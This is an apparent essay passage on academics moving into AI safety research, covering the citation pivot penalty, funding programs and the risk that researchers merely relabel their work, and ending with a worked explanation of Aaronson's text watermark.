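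Suppose a number theorist's recent papers contain 100 references, 50 to each of two mathematics journals. Her new paper has 40 references, 10 to each of those journals and 20 to a machine learning journal. The reference counts by journal are (50, 50, 0) and (10, 10, 20). The top of the fraction is 500 + 500 + 0 = 1,000, and the bottom is about 70.7 × 24.5, or 1,732. The pivot size is therefore 1 − 0.58 = 0.42. If the new paper cited only the machine learning journal, the pivot size would be 1.

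A score of 0.42 is lower than an ordinary paper's, even though half of this paper is about another subject. *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (2024), an earlier version of the study, reports a median of 0.60 for papers published in 2020 on subjects other than COVID-19. Real authors cite dozens of journals in proportions that change from paper to paper, so they score well above zero without changing topic, and an actual number theorist's half-and-half paper would probably score higher than 0.42. The score also depends on how references are divided among journals. If the number theorist in this example split her 20 machine learning references between two journals, her score would fall to 0.29, though she would have moved just as far.

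The measure is least reliable in computer science. Publication databases treat each year's conference proceedings as a new journal, so a machine learning professor who always cites the latest papers from the same conference can appear to change direction every year. Larger pivots went with lower impact in all but ten of the 153 fields. Three of those ten were small computing subfields, but the larger computing fields followed the general pattern.

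### The size of the penalty

Hill and colleagues, like Tripodi and colleagues, mainly counted hits, the top 5% of papers by citations. They also tried several other outcomes.

| Outcome | Smallest pivots | Largest pivots |
|---|---|---|
| Paper becomes a hit | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| Average citations, compared with field and year | 30% above the mean | 55% below the mean |
| Average citation percentile | 58th | 36th |
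| Preprint later published | Nearly all | About two-thirds |
| Patent among the 5% most cited | 8.0% | 3.8% |

For 1.3 million papers published in 2010, a straight line summarizes the relationship:

Chance of a hit ≈ 9.1% − 6.9% × pivot size

The number theorist's half-and-half paper would have a 6.2% chance of becoming a hit, compared with 2.2% for a paper that cited only machine learning. These are averages over all of science and shouldn't be taken as a forecast for her.

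Hill and colleagues found that papers with small pivots were three to seven times as likely as papers with large ones to be highly cited, at thresholds from the top 10% up to the top 0.1%. Researchers who moved far wrote more novel papers, by a measure much like the one in Tripodi and colleagues' study. But their papers lacked the conventional material that usually surrounds a new idea in a successful paper, presumably because the researchers hadn't learned it yet.

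The penalty also became steeper over the five decades in 88% of fields. Hill and colleagues think this fits a long trend toward specialization, since a newcomer has more to learn before contributing anything. A physicist who changed subject in 1975 is therefore an encouraging but possibly misleading example for one who wants to do so now.

### Whether moving causes the loss

Hill and colleagues also compared papers by the same person, because weaker researchers might change direction more often. Work closest to a researcher's earlier research was 2.1 percentage points more likely to be a hit than that person's other papers, and the most distant work was 1.8 points less likely. Given the average hit rate of 5%, that is roughly 7% for the closest work and 3% for the most distant. The gap is smaller than in the raw data but still more than twofold.

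People may also move when their old work is going badly, so Hill and colleagues looked at researchers who were pushed to move by an outside event. When a journal retracts a paper, scientists who had been building on it may have to look for something else. Hill's team compared 18,505 authors who had cited someone else's paper at least twice before its retraction with similar authors who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the affected authors' pivots grew by 0.037 and their hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points, relative to the comparison group.

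This is good evidence that something about the retraction hurt their later work, but the move may not be the only cause. If it were the only cause, a pivot from 0 to 1 would mean a drop of about 19 percentage points, more than twice the estimate from the ordinary comparison. Some of these researchers had probably lost a method or result they needed. They also had to leave an area in trouble, whereas a number theorist who turns to AI safety usually leaves work that is going well.

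### The COVID-19 test

COVID-19 attracted researchers from nearly every field in 2020. Hill and colleagues searched titles and abstracts and found about 95,500 papers on it from that year. The median pivot for these papers was 0.82, compared with 0.60 for other papers. A specialist in coronaviruses and other bat viruses scored 0.18 on a paper about isolating the new virus. A researcher who had worked on HIV and influenza vaccines scored 0.51 on a paper about a COVID-19 vaccine. Another, who had published on the statistics of crime and on how things spread through networks, scored 0.95 on a paper about forecasting the pandemic.

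The pandemic papers were too recent for their citations to be informative, so Hill and colleagues judged each one by the share of its journal's papers from 2000 to 2019 that had become hits. The pandemic papers did well on average, but the further the authors had moved from their earlier research, the worse their papers did. This penalty remained after the researchers controlled for the authors' earlier impact, their age, the size of the team, the number of new coauthors and whether the paper acknowledged a grant.

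The penalty varied considerably across fields. Among pandemic papers, larger pivots went with lower impact in only 60% of the 111 fields that had at least 20 such papers, compared with 90% of fields among other papers that year. Some of the exceptions are surely due to chance, because 20 papers are too few to estimate a slope. But the penalty may really have been weaker in some fields when demand was so high.

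The pandemic is the closest parallel to a sudden rise in demand for AI safety research. In both cases an outside event made a subject important to everyone at once, there were too few specialists, and people with established records in other subjects volunteered. In more than 80% of fields, authors who wrote on COVID-19 had longer careers than those who didn't, and in a similar share they had a better citation record. If AI safety follows the same pattern, papers on it could be cited often on average because the subject is popular, while a newcomer's papers are still cited less than a specialist's. A professor whose first safety paper attracted more citations than her old work could easily mistake the subject's popularity for her own aptitude.

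The study covered only the first year of the pandemic, when people published within months of changing subject. Someone moving to AI safety can spend a year reading first, which should reduce the penalty. But virologists could tell a newcomer exactly what the virus was and what a vaccine had to do. If Wentworth is right that the hardest problems in alignment still lack a good formulation, outsiders have more to learn there, with less material to help them.

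### What softened the penalty

Pandemic papers had about 1.5 more authors than was typical in their fields, and more of those authors were working together for the first time. Larger teams and teams with new coauthors had more impact, but within each kind of team, papers with larger pivots still did worse.

A specialist coauthor may still help. Hill and colleagues gave each paper the average pivot of its authors. If a number theorist with a pivot of 1 wrote with an alignment researcher whose pivot was 0.2, the average would be 0.6, and the line for 2010 would predict a 4.9% chance of a hit instead of 2.2%. Nobody has tested whether such pairs do that well, but the prediction is a reason to write one's first safety papers with someone who already knows the literature.

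A connection to the new field also seems to affect how others judge an outsider. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found a pivot penalty in admissions to doctoral programs, when applicants have little expertise or reputation to lose. A recommendation letter from someone who had published in the target field seemed to reduce the penalty by about three-quarters, though it may only have reassured the admissions committee. Students who changed discipline were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work.

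Reputation explains part of the penalty for established researchers as well. When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same author in the same journal, which had much the same readers, the penalty was 26% smaller. Most of it remained, which suggests that the main problem is the work rather than its reception.

The evidence on career stage is mixed, and it doesn't establish whether a professor of fifty would face a larger or smaller penalty than a postdoc for the same move. In the papers from 2010, the penalty became slightly steeper with each year of an author's career. Hill and colleagues call this effect small, but over twenty years it would make the penalty about a third larger. When they compared papers by the same person, among authors with equal recent output, the penalty looked steepest in the first three years of a career and least steep after ten. Those estimates are too imprecise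 to rank the groups.

Papers that involved larger pivots had lower impact whether or not they acknowledged a grant. Papers that did acknowledge one usually involved small pivots, since grants tend to support work the applicant already does.

### Objections to the study

The Unjournal, which pays for public reviews of working papers, commissioned one evaluation of the 2024 version. Kao and Reinstein (2025) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that the evaluator praised the data and breadth but thought the study underexplored the benefits of pivoting. The evaluator also suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer might explain the results, and questioned measuring distance by journals instead of fields.

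Hill and colleagues had already answered some of this. They found a similar penalty when they counted citations over different periods, so slow recognition is unlikely to be the main cause, though ten years may still be too short for some work in mathematics. They also found the penalty when they used 154 broad fields instead of journals. The suggestion about journal preferences is harder to rule out. If editors have come to favor papers that resemble the rest of their journal, the penalty could have grown without outsiders' work getting any worse.

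The complaint about benefits seems the most important for AI safety. The study compares each paper with the author's work from the previous three years, so a professor who stays in her new subject soon stops counting as a newcomer. It therefore measures the penalty during the transition much better than what she might achieve ten years later. A newcomer may also benefit a field in ways that her citations don't reflect, such as by training students who know both subjects. According to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*, Nature's own editorial on the study argued that science should encourage and reward people who move.

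### What citations miss

Hill and colleagues checked whether the penalty only reflected academic taste. Papers with the largest pivots were 43% less likely than those with the smallest to be cited in a patent. Among patents held by listed companies, those with the largest pivots were worth 29% less, judging by how the owner's share price moved on the day of the grant. So engineers and investors also seem to find work less useful when it follows a large pivot. But citations, patents and share prices don't measure whether an AI system is safe.

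*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) followed American scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues and then had trouble getting funding. Those who changed topic had less citation impact than those who didn't, but they lost less of their American funding.

The penalty is also small compared with the other disputed quantities. The same person's chance of a hit is a little more than half lower for their most distant work than for their closest. Under Leech's discount, redirecting makes a professor five times as useful to AI safety. If hits are a fair proxy for quality, the move would still more than double her contribution even with the penalty. Skeptics and believers differ far more than that about the chance of a catastrophe, so a professor's view of the danger should usually matter more to her decision than the pivot penalty does. The penalty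 may be harder for her to dismiss if she has a student who needs two good papers by next year.

### A publication record in 2026

The papers Hill and colleagues studied all date from 2020 or earlier, when a difficult theorem was good evidence that its author had understood something difficult. AI has since produced proofs of results as famous as the generalized Riemann hypothesis. In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, Feige wrote in August 2026 that papers made almost entirely by AI and good enough for the major conferences in theoretical computer science were becoming more common.

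Those conferences have had to react quickly. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, and its committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more if it did nothing. Even with new restrictions, STOC's public list contains 1,665. The committee's *Explaining the New Policies* gives volume as one reason for the changes. Another is that people can now use AI to solve an important open problem without understanding it or knowing why anyone cares about it, and that their talks are useless.

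STOC 2027 limits each author to five submissions. All authors must be human and named, post the paper publicly before the deadline, and disclose any substantive use of AI. They must also send the committee a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one of them appears and explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the presentation. The committee calls these rules an experiment.

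The video rule is a clear sign that the value of a publication record has changed. A leading conference in a mathematical subject now asks for separate evidence that authors understand their proofs, even when the proofs are correct and important. This matters to anyone who changes subject, because a theorist who used AI to prove something about alignment after a month's reading might have a correct paper and still be unable to explain why the result was worth proving.

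ICLR, a machine learning conference, now limits submissions from groups in which no author is qualified to review, which creates a different obstacle for outsiders. According to STOC's committee, ICLR received 60,000 submissions for 2027, three times as many as the year before. In the year before the limit, ICLR rejected a quarter of the papers from such groups without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers whose authors were on the program committee. ICLR says many of these papers were excellent and that it doesn't mean to exclude people for lack of credentials. But the limit could well affect an eminent number theorist who has never published in machine learning, which would give her another reason to find a coauthor who has.

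Hiring may shift in favor of researchers who change subject. In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts describes a common practice in Europe, where applicants choose three papers for the committee to read and the full list serves only to show experience. She argues that this solves the problem of AI-written papers, because nobody gains by producing a fourth. A slow year after a change of subject would then do almost no harm to applicants who already had three strong papers. The practice wouldn't help with the lower chance that any given new paper will be among their best.

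*Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) explains why the loss of value goes beyond hiring. Mathematicians used to judge a result largely by how hard it was to prove. Now that machines can supply proofs, Braverman, a theorist at Princeton, thinks mathematicians have to decide openly which questions deserve attention. He compares them to appraisers who mark down gold after someone invents alchemy, and sees nothing dishonest in the markdown. He also thinks society will need people with mathematical training to keep humans in charge of machines, but he offers this as a reason to sustain mathematics, not to leave it.

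AI lowers the value of the papers a mathematician would give up by moving to AI safety, but it may raise the value of those she has already written. A difficult proof from 2015 is still good evidence of her own ability, and a student who starts now can't acquire such evidence. It is less clear whether the pivot penalty itself will shrink. AI can explain an unfamiliar literature to a newcomer, which is the help that Hill and colleagues' results suggest newcomers need most. But specialists have the same tools. Only 5% of papers in a field can be among its 5% most cited, so newcomers will gain on this measure only if AI helps them more than it helps specialists.

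## Whether grants move research or only its description

A professor who turns to AI safety needs time to learn the subject and money for students and postdocs. Since 2015, foundations, governments and companies have offered money for this purpose. The money may draw researchers into AI safety, but it may also go to people who were moving there anyway, or to applicants who describe their existing work as AI safety.

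### What Aaronson's grant can buy

According to Good Ventures, the foundation that has supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, Aaronson's grant is $1.65 million over three years, or $550,000 a year. A university keeps part of a grant as overhead, which it charges for buildings and administration on top of the direct costs of research. If the overhead rate is *h*, the amount left for research is

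Money for research = total grant / (1 + *h*)

The table gives two possible one-year budgets. The rates and salaries are assumptions, meant to be roughly realistic for an American computer science department. Each person's cost includes benefits and, for students, tuition. Philanthropic funders usually pay a low overhead rate, while the rate on federal grants often exceeds 50%.

| | Overhead of 15% | Overhead of 58% |
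|---|---|---|
| Left after overhead | $478,000 | $348,000 |
| Professor's summer salary | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Computing and travel | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Postdocs, at $100,000 each | 2 | 1 |
| Doctoral students, at $75,000 each | 2 | 2 |
| Unspent | $38,000 | $8,000 |

On these assumptions, the grant pays for three or four people, which is enough to change most of what a small theory group does. A machine learning professor with eight students and large computing bills could accept the same grant and leave most of the group's work unchanged.

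The money also runs out after three years, and a doctorate takes four to six. A professor who uses such a grant to recruit new doctoral students is therefore betting that the funder will renew it or that someone else will pay.

Aaronson already had students working on alignment when he announced the grant. He planned to continue with some of the topics he had thought about at OpenAI, including interpretability and cryptographic backdoors (hidden ways to make a model misbehave). The grant therefore expanded safety work he had already begun. Its main effect is probably on the postdocs and students it pays for, some of whom would otherwise have worked on something else.

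### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, estimated how much money it takes to change what a scientist studies. The estimate uses data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Most NIH applicants propose their own topics, but NIH also runs competitions that set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as pediatric brain tumors.

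Myers knew who had entered each competition, how much money NIH was offering and how close the topic was to each scientist's earlier papers. He measured closeness with an algorithm that the National Library of Medicine uses to compare documents. For documents *a* and *b*, it sums over all topics *j*:

Similarity of *a* and *b* = Σ *w*(*j*, *a*) × *w*(*j*, *b*)

*w*(*j*, *x*) = *λ*(*j*, *x*) × √(1 / *f*(*j*))

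Here *λ* reflects how often the topic appears in document *x*, and *f* is how common the topic is across all documents. If one topic is 100 times rarer than another, sharing it adds 100 times as much to the score. Two papers on dengue fever therefore get a much higher similarity score than two papers that both mention proteins.

He then assumed that each scientist weighs the value of a grant against the effort of applying. Applying is less attractive when the topic is distant and more attractive when the fund is larger, so he could estimate from scientists' decisions how much extra money makes up for a given distance. He concluded that moving a scientist by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in expected funding. An early version of the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year.

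One standard deviation is a small move. In an online appendix, Myers imagines a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A close next project would be to test a dengue vaccine in the same species, and an average one would be to test a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, also in rhesus monkeys. By his estimate, the virologist would need four times the expected funding to find the average project as attractive as the close one. Myers (2019) gives another version of the result in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, in which a scientist would want roughly $4 million to change 30% of their science, much more than NIH awards under any of its common grants.

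The topic also affects who applies far more than the money does. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being among the 1% of scientists whose work was closest to a competition's topic affected entry about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile of closeness.

Redirecting a professor toward AI safety probably costs less than these figures suggest. Taken literally, they imply that $1.65 million is too little to change even a third of a professor's research, and that the $5 million fellowship Colbourn proposed for people like Terence Tao was reasonably priced. But part of the cost in biomedicine is equipment that a theorist doesn't need, and a single instrument can easily exceed $100,000. The estimate also concerns expected funding. A scientist with a one-in-five chance of winning $5 million can expect $1 million, so a funder who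 offers a grant outright can spend much less than one who makes people compete. NIH staff also told Myers that they used these competitions to fill gaps in what the agency supported. Scientists may have neglected those topics because they disliked them, whereas many find AI safety interesting.

More importantly, some professors have a reason to move into AI safety that is unrelated to the grant. Someone who thinks AI may kill her children might accept less money to do the work than she gets now. Myers's estimate is a better guide to professors who don't care about AI safety, and it suggests that funders should mostly leave them alone. That fits what Yudkowsky's advisers told him about offering money to people who weren't interested.

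Myers found that the premium may still be worth paying, because the scientists who pursued targeted grants appeared to be more productive. He also noticed that hardly any major funder pays scientists just to change their laboratories' focus, since funders almost always expect results. The semester at Tsimerman's institute, where faculty can try AI safety before committing, comes close to the kind of support he thought was missing.

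### After the award, and after a rejection

Myers also tested whether winning a grant changed scientists' research. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic NIH had chosen. Both effects faded after four to five years.

Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, studied 10,475 grant recipients in Britain in physics, engineering and bioscience. They matched people who had won grants on topics chosen by the funder with similar people who had won grants for their own ideas. Those working on the funder's topics changed their research more during the grant. After the grants ended, both groups tended to move back toward their earlier topics.

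A Swedish study gives more reason for doubt. Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, examined grant competitions the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research held on topics it wanted to strengthen. They compared winners, rejected applicants and similar scientists in the same fields who hadn't applied. Applicants moved toward the funder's topic more than non-applicants did, but winners and rejected applicants moved at a similar rate.

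Applicants may already have been moving toward the topic. Writing the proposal may also have given them ideas and collaborators that they kept after the rejection, or they may have found money elsewhere. Mancuso and Broström don't claim to have separated these explanations. Their result conflicts with Myers's, perhaps because an American medical laboratory has more trouble continuing without a grant than a Swedish university group does. If the Swedish pattern holds in AI safety, a funder that announces a competition could influence many researchers, including most of those it turns down, and its grants would not account for all the change in the winners' work.

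Brady, Traag and colleagues are running a larger comparison, *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*. They collected more than 10,000 grants from 100 targeted programs and over 80,000 from 70 other programs, and are comparing recipients' topics before and after each award. The other grants provide a baseline, because scientists' topics change even without targeted funding. In 2025 the team described a close alignment between targeted funding and what recipients published. This could mean that the funding changed their research or that funders chose people who were already doing the research they wanted.

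None of these studies covers AI safety, but the fading that Myers, Madsen and Nielsen found suggests that one grant will seldom keep a professor in AI safety unless she has come to care about the field or can find another grant.

### The first grants, in 2015

Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in January 2015, and the institute chose 37 of the almost 300 teams that applied for a share. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) gives the total as $7 million and the largest award as $1.5 million, while the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* puts the total at $6.5 million. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000. The grants lasted up to three years, and according to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, another $4 million was being held back for whichever areas looked most promising.

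The summaries show how broad the program was. One team planned to build simple models of AI systems that don't resist correction by their programmers. Another wanted to hold a one-day meeting in Washington about AI and jobs. A third planned to improve program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program to match a few examples from the user. Existing tools returned programs that fit the examples but weren't what the user wanted, so the researchers proposed to borrow ideas from linguistics about how people infer one another's intentions.

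The synthesis project looks more like safety research now than it did in 2015, because getting a model to do what a user means is a large part of alignment. A skeptic at the time could have called it ordinary computer science with a sentence about AI safety added. A project's subject alone is therefore not enough to judge whether it has been relabelled.

Some recipients became central to the field, but the grants did little to start them on it. Stuart Russell received one and opened his center at Berkeley the following year, though he had already warned publicly about superintelligent AI in 2014. Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, received one to study systems guided by what a human operator would have done, and he too had already been writing about the problem. The program may have shown other academics that they could win peer-reviewed grants for work on AI safety.

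### The National Science Foundation's program

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) used its grant rules to try to prevent one kind of relabelling. Its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals for $20 million in grants over two years, and Open Philanthropy gave the program $5 million. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over up to three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over up to four.

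Applicants had to explain in plain English what safety meant for their system, list the conditions under which it would hold and plan a rigorous test. NSF refused to consider proposals that would increase safety mainly as a side effect of better ordinary performance, such as higher accuracy on standard tasks. Ren and colleagues measured this problem in safety benchmarks a year later. Under NSF's rule, a professor could not qualify by presenting a more accurate image classifier as a safer one.

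The rule did not exclude researchers who already worked on safety in an older sense. NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, most of which concerned robots, self-driving cars, power systems or general methods for autonomous machines. Only two, one at Harvard and the other at UCLA and the University of Illinois, were clearly about AI that generates text or other sequences. Crashes caused by self-driving cars are a real harm, and these researchers did what the program asked. But it would be a mistake to count the whole $10.9 million as money for preventing an AI catastrophe, or all 11 groups as new to safety.

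NSF now lists the program as archived, and its last deadline was in January 2024. In 2026 NSF and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a program called AI Forge. NSF's *AI Forge* describes a focus on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to deliberate attack. These topics are much closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers, although the program's stated purpose is national security. In late August 2026, AI Forge had 129 participating institutions but no open challenges or active projects, so it had not yet changed anyone's research.

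### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, started the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, charities and companies. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compares that sum with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy spent on technical alignment and oversight in 2024, and with the £59 million for an earlier British program, Safeguarded AI.

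By the time UK AISI announced the first grants, total funding had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, which is about 7% of applications and nearly 60% of the shortlist. Divided equally, £27 million would give each project £450,000.

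AISI sought people from outside the field. The UK government's *Alignment Project* invited applications from researchers who were "just beginning to explore" the subject, and planned to assign each shortlisted team an AISI adviser for four weeks to help improve its proposal. Successful teams could also get computing resources and continued advice from alignment researchers. This help might reduce the pivot penalty. The recipients include the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, and the Stanford physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli.

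The circle of established people is still small. UK AISI lists Yoshua Bengio, the founder of LawZero, as one of the project's expert advisers, and LawZero won a grant. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, so Bengio did not necessarily help judge LawZero's. But an outsider who worries that a few people set the agenda would notice the overlap.

A second round apparently didn't open in 2026. When AISI announced the 60 grants, it said applications for the next round would open in the summer, and UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* said the same in March 2026. But by August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that the institute was unlikely to run a similar program that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A professor who spent the spring preparing a proposal for the second round would have been unable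 to submit it. Such changes give academics good reason to hesitate before building a group around one funder's interest.

### Other money and its terms

Schmidt Sciences, the research foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, is one of the Alignment Project's backers. It also started its own $10 million AI safety program in 2025.

AISI's Challenge Fund makes smaller awards, of £50,000 to £200,000 per project (UK AISI, *Grants*). It normally pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient reports on agreed milestones. A large university can pay salaries while it waits, but a small nonprofit may struggle to. The fund also asks for research that wouldn't happen without the money. This rule would work very well against relabelling if AISI could check it, but AISI has to rely on applicants to say what they would have done otherwise, and they may not be sure themselves.

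Some companies' grants cover only computing. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits on the company's own service for safety research on open-weight models. Credits can make an experiment possible for a student who already has a salary, but they don't pay for a new student.

| Program | Total | Recipients | Size and length |
|---|---|---|---|
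| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | $6.5–7 million | 37 of almost 300 applicants | Up to $1.5 million, up to three years |
| NSF's safe learning program, 2023–24 | $20 million planned | 11 projects in the $10.9 million announcement | Up to $1.5 million, up to four years |
| Alignment Project, 2025 | £27 million | 60 of more than 800 applicants | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Open Philanthropy's grant to Aaronson's group, 2025 | $1.65 million | One group | Three years |

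All of these awards are far below the $4 million in Myers's estimate. Either professors can switch to AI safety for much less than he would predict, or most of the money has gone to people who needed little incentive to switch.

### New centers

Funders and governments have also paid for whole centers. Coefficient Giving supports a center for conceptual research at Carnegie Mellon University. CoRe Safe AI's *Conceptual Research on Safe AI* argues that experiments on current models are valuable but that focusing only on them could distract researchers from problems that haven't appeared yet. The center is unusual among academic programs because it funds research on the kind of question that Wentworth and Yudkowsky accuse universities of avoiding.

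In November 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul announced that Jeannette Wing, Columbia University's executive vice president for research, would serve as interim co-director of the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, a new center at Binghamton University. The initiative brings together more than 80 researchers, according to *Jeannette Wing, executive vice president for research, named co-director of AI safety* (Keswani, 2026).

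The figure of 80 is weak evidence of how many people have changed direction. A new center can usually fill its staff list quickly, because existing professors can join without giving up their departments or their other projects. Some will start new work with the people they meet there, while others will only list the affiliation on their web pages. A better measure would be how many of the 80 have a student whose thesis topic wouldn't have existed without the center.

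### How to tell whether the work changed

Someone could test the effect of grants by comparing winners with people who nearly won. Let *B* be the share of a researcher's papers that concern AI safety before the competition and *A* the share afterward, averaged over each group. Then

Effect of the grant = (*A* − *B*) for winners − (*A* − *B*) for rejected applicants

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the winners' share rises from 10% to 45% and the rejected applicants' share rises from 10% to 35%. The grant added 10 percentage points, but a funder who looked only at its winners would have claimed 35. The Alignment Project has an unusually good comparison group in the 41 proposals it shortlisted but didn't fund, since those teams had also passed a first assessment and worked on a full application.

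The calculation depends on how one decides that a paper concerns AI safety. Titles and abstracts are the easiest evidence to collect, but also the easiest for an author to rewrite. Checking the references too would be better, for example with the pivot measure that Hill and colleagues used. If a group's abstracts begin to mention alignment but the group keeps citing the same journals in the same proportions, one can reasonably suspect relabelling. This is not proof, because a cryptographer who writes the first good definition of safety for an AI agent may still cite mostly cryptography.

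Somebody therefore has to read a sample of the papers. One useful test is to cross out every sentence that mentions safety. If the question, method and conclusion still make sense, the author probably added safety to work already under way. If the choice of question no longer makes sense, safety affected the research. It also helps to read papers from two or three years after the grant ended, to see whether the group returned to its earlier research.

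The public record is too thin to do this properly for any of the AI safety programs, but it allows a rough look at a few people. Aaronson's grant changed the size of his alignment group more than its direction. Silverstein had already helped develop the training method that she will test with her Alignment Project grant. She will examine whether the method trains models faster and improves their performance, and NSF's rule might have excluded a project that did only this. She will also examine whether the method can steer training toward aligned behavior. If the papers are mostly about that question, the grant will have funded something new. Bergemann and Morris are applying the economics of incentives and information, subjects they know well, to the control of AI. Their work will count as a change in research if the AI problem forces them to change the theory.

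A familiar method is poor evidence that a physicist has merely relabelled her existing work, since reviewers would be right to reject her for proposing methods she has never used. If the grant has moved her research, the question she asks and the evidence that would prove her wrong should both have changed.

These funders also cannot account for all of the growth in AI safety. Most of the recent safety papers in the conference tracker had no visible connection to the field's best-known donors, though government grants may have funded some of them.

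### Cuts to ordinary science funding

AI safety funding also becomes more attractive when other funding is cut. When Aaronson announced his grant in the spring of 2025, he cited a report in *Science* that NSF had just halved the number of graduate fellowships it awarded. He was almost certain the cut had directly affected students he knew.

The cuts don't explain his own move, because he had joined OpenAI to work on safety in 2022. They could still affect an undecided colleague. Myers estimates that quadrupling the money for a new topic makes up for one standard deviation of distance. If so, cutting the expected money for the old topic to a quarter should have roughly the same effect. Even a cut that severe would move a scientist only about as far as from studying one monkey vaccine to studying another. By this estimate, cuts alone are unlikely to turn many quantum theorists into alignment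 researchers.

Cuts to other science funding are more likely to encourage researchers to relabel their work than to change subject. A theorist who has lost her usual grant and sees a new competition for AI safety can rewrite the first page of her proposal in a week, while a real change of subject might take two years. Funders should therefore expect more applications in years when other funding is cut, and should read them more skeptically. They may also get some excellent applicants who had wanted to move for a while and now have little to lose.

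The loss of fellowships may affect students more than professors. A student with a fellowship can work on anything that interests her and her adviser, while one paid from the adviser's grant usually has to work on the subject of that grant. With fewer fellowships, more students depend on the grants their advisers can win. A theory group that replaces quantum money with safety money could therefore move several students into AI safety even if the professor's own interests don't change.

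## Old methods on new problems: theoretical computer science, economics and physics

Theoretical computer scientists, economists and physicists who take up AI safety usually start with the methods they already know. When judging their work, it helps to ask whether the safety problem shaped it or they picked a problem to suit their methods, which is known as streetlighting. Researchers whose work was shaped by the problem had to ask a question they wouldn't otherwise have asked, and probably had to change their methods to answer it. Such work can still be useless, so it also matters whether anyone has tried the result on a real AI system.

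Of the methods that four prominent academics brought to AI safety, only Scott Aaronson's watermark for AI-written text closely resembles one in a widely used product. Daniel Murfet has used algebraic geometry to make predictions that held fairly well in small models and less well in a larger one. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris have theorems about controlling AI agents but haven't yet tried them on one. Eva Silverstein has used physics to improve a training method but has no safety result so far.

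### Aaronson's watermark

Aaronson described the watermark in a 2022 talk at the University of Texas, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. He said he had looked for projects that could be deployed in current systems, that addressed a real safety worry, and to which theoretical computer science could contribute. He had worried that nothing would meet all three conditions. The watermark did, because nearly every misuse of a language model that he could think of, from plagiarism to mass propaganda, required hiding that a model wrote the text.

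A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step it gives every candidate a probability *p*, and the company's server then normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson changed only the random pick. As he explained to Filan (2023), who interviews AI safety researchers for a podcast, a pseudorandom function assigns each candidate a number *r* between 0 and 1. It computes *r* from a secret key, the last few tokens and the candidate itself. The numbers look random to anyone without the key, but anyone who has it can compute them again later. The server then chooses the candidate with the largest value of

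*r*^(1/*p*)

Suppose there are two candidate words with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and their values of *r* are 0.5 and 0.9. Then

First word: 0.5^(1/0.7) ≈ 0.37

Second word: 0.9^(1/0.3) ≈ 0.70

The server writes the second word, although the model rated it less likely.

This might seem to distort the text, but the exponent 1/*p* favors likely words by exactly the right amount. If *r* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that *r*^(1/*p*) is below some value *x* is *x*^*p*. A word wins if all its rivals have lower values, and the rivals' probabilities add up to 1 − *p*. So for word *i*,

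Chance that word *i* wins = ∫₀¹ *pᵢ* *x*^(*pᵢ* − 1) × *x*^(1 − *pᵢ*) d*x* = *pᵢ*

The first factor is the probability density of the word's own value, and the second is the probability that all the other words' values are lower. The powers of *x* cancel, leaving *pᵢ*. Over many different contexts, the server outputs the first word 70% of the time and the second 30%, as it would without a watermark.

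To check a text, someone with the key recomputes *r* for each token. In text from another source, those values average 0.5. In watermarked text they tend to be higher, because a high *r* made each token more likely to be chosen. A convenient score for each token is ln(1/(1 − *r*)), which averages 1 in ordinary text. For choices between two words with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the watermarked average is about 1.45. A hundred such choices would total about 145 on average, compared with 100 in ordinary text, where the standard deviation would be 10.

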